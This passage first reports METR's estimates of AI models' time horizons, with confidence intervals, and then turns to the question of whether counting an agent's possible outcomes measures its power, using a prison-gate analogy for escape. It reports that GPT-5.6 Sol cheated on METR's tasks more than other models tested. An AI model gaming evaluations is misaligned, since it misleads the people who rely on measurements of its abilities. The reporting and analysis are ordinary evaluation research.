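METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The horizons do not measure how long the AI works, which is usually much less. The table gives METR's estimates as Metavert recorded them in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

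| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens these horizons by a factor of four to ten. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure that either difference is real.

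METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Extending the curve through the two Mythos Preview figures would put the 99% horizon between three and four minutes, but that extrapolation is unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A small change in ability could therefore move a horizon a long way within that range.

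The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant. AISI likewise estimated in November 2025 that horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. It later roughly halved that doubling time. Models are becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length, but the tasks they can do half the time are still several times longer than those they can do reliably.

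The figures for the newest models are less certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Success was hard to recognise with GPT-5.6 Sol because METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regards neither figure as robust.

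Success rates at real work vary with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

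Reliable performance at such work may also lag well behind performance on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible, which might explain part of the difference. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success at any length.

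### Whether these cases support counting possibilities

The examples of retries and disasters show that small chances can matter, but not that simply counting possible outcomes is the right way to include them. The count is the same for the prison gate and the fire exit, because each can open, but the prisoner has hundreds of tries and the residents may have one. To tell the two apart, an assessor needs the probability that a try succeeds and the number of tries.

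The probability sum can easily include both. If an agent can try for an outcome up to *k* times, starting over after each failure, its chance of success rises from V(*o*) to 1 − (1 − V(*o*))ᵏ. Adding this up over all outcomes gives the following totals, with *p* = 0.01 in the long-shot case.

| Case | 1 try | 8 tries | 300 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-switch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
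| Lottery | 1 | 7.97 | 259 | 1,000 |
| Noisy selector | 3.6 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Long-shot | 2.01 | 2.08 | 2.95 | 3 |

The last column is the outcome count. Counting possible outcomes therefore measures power correctly for an agent with unlimited, independent and harmless tries, but overstates the power of any other agent that depends on luck. If the agent instead has to succeed in all *k* tries, each outcome contributes V(*o*)ᵏ, the same as with a reliability exponent of *k*. As *k* grows, the totals approach 4, 0, 0 and 2, which are the threshold counts at θ = 1.

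The outcome count still has one advantage despite this reply. Proving that an agent cannot reach a bad state requires only a list of possible transitions, not estimates of their probabilities. The proof holds for any number of tries or copies, even if their failures share a cause. A guard who distrusts the estimated probabilities has good reason to want such a proof, but one is rarely available because a little noise makes almost every state possible. A prison governor choosing between a better lock and a nightly patrol needs to know how often the gate fails and how many nights the prisoner has.
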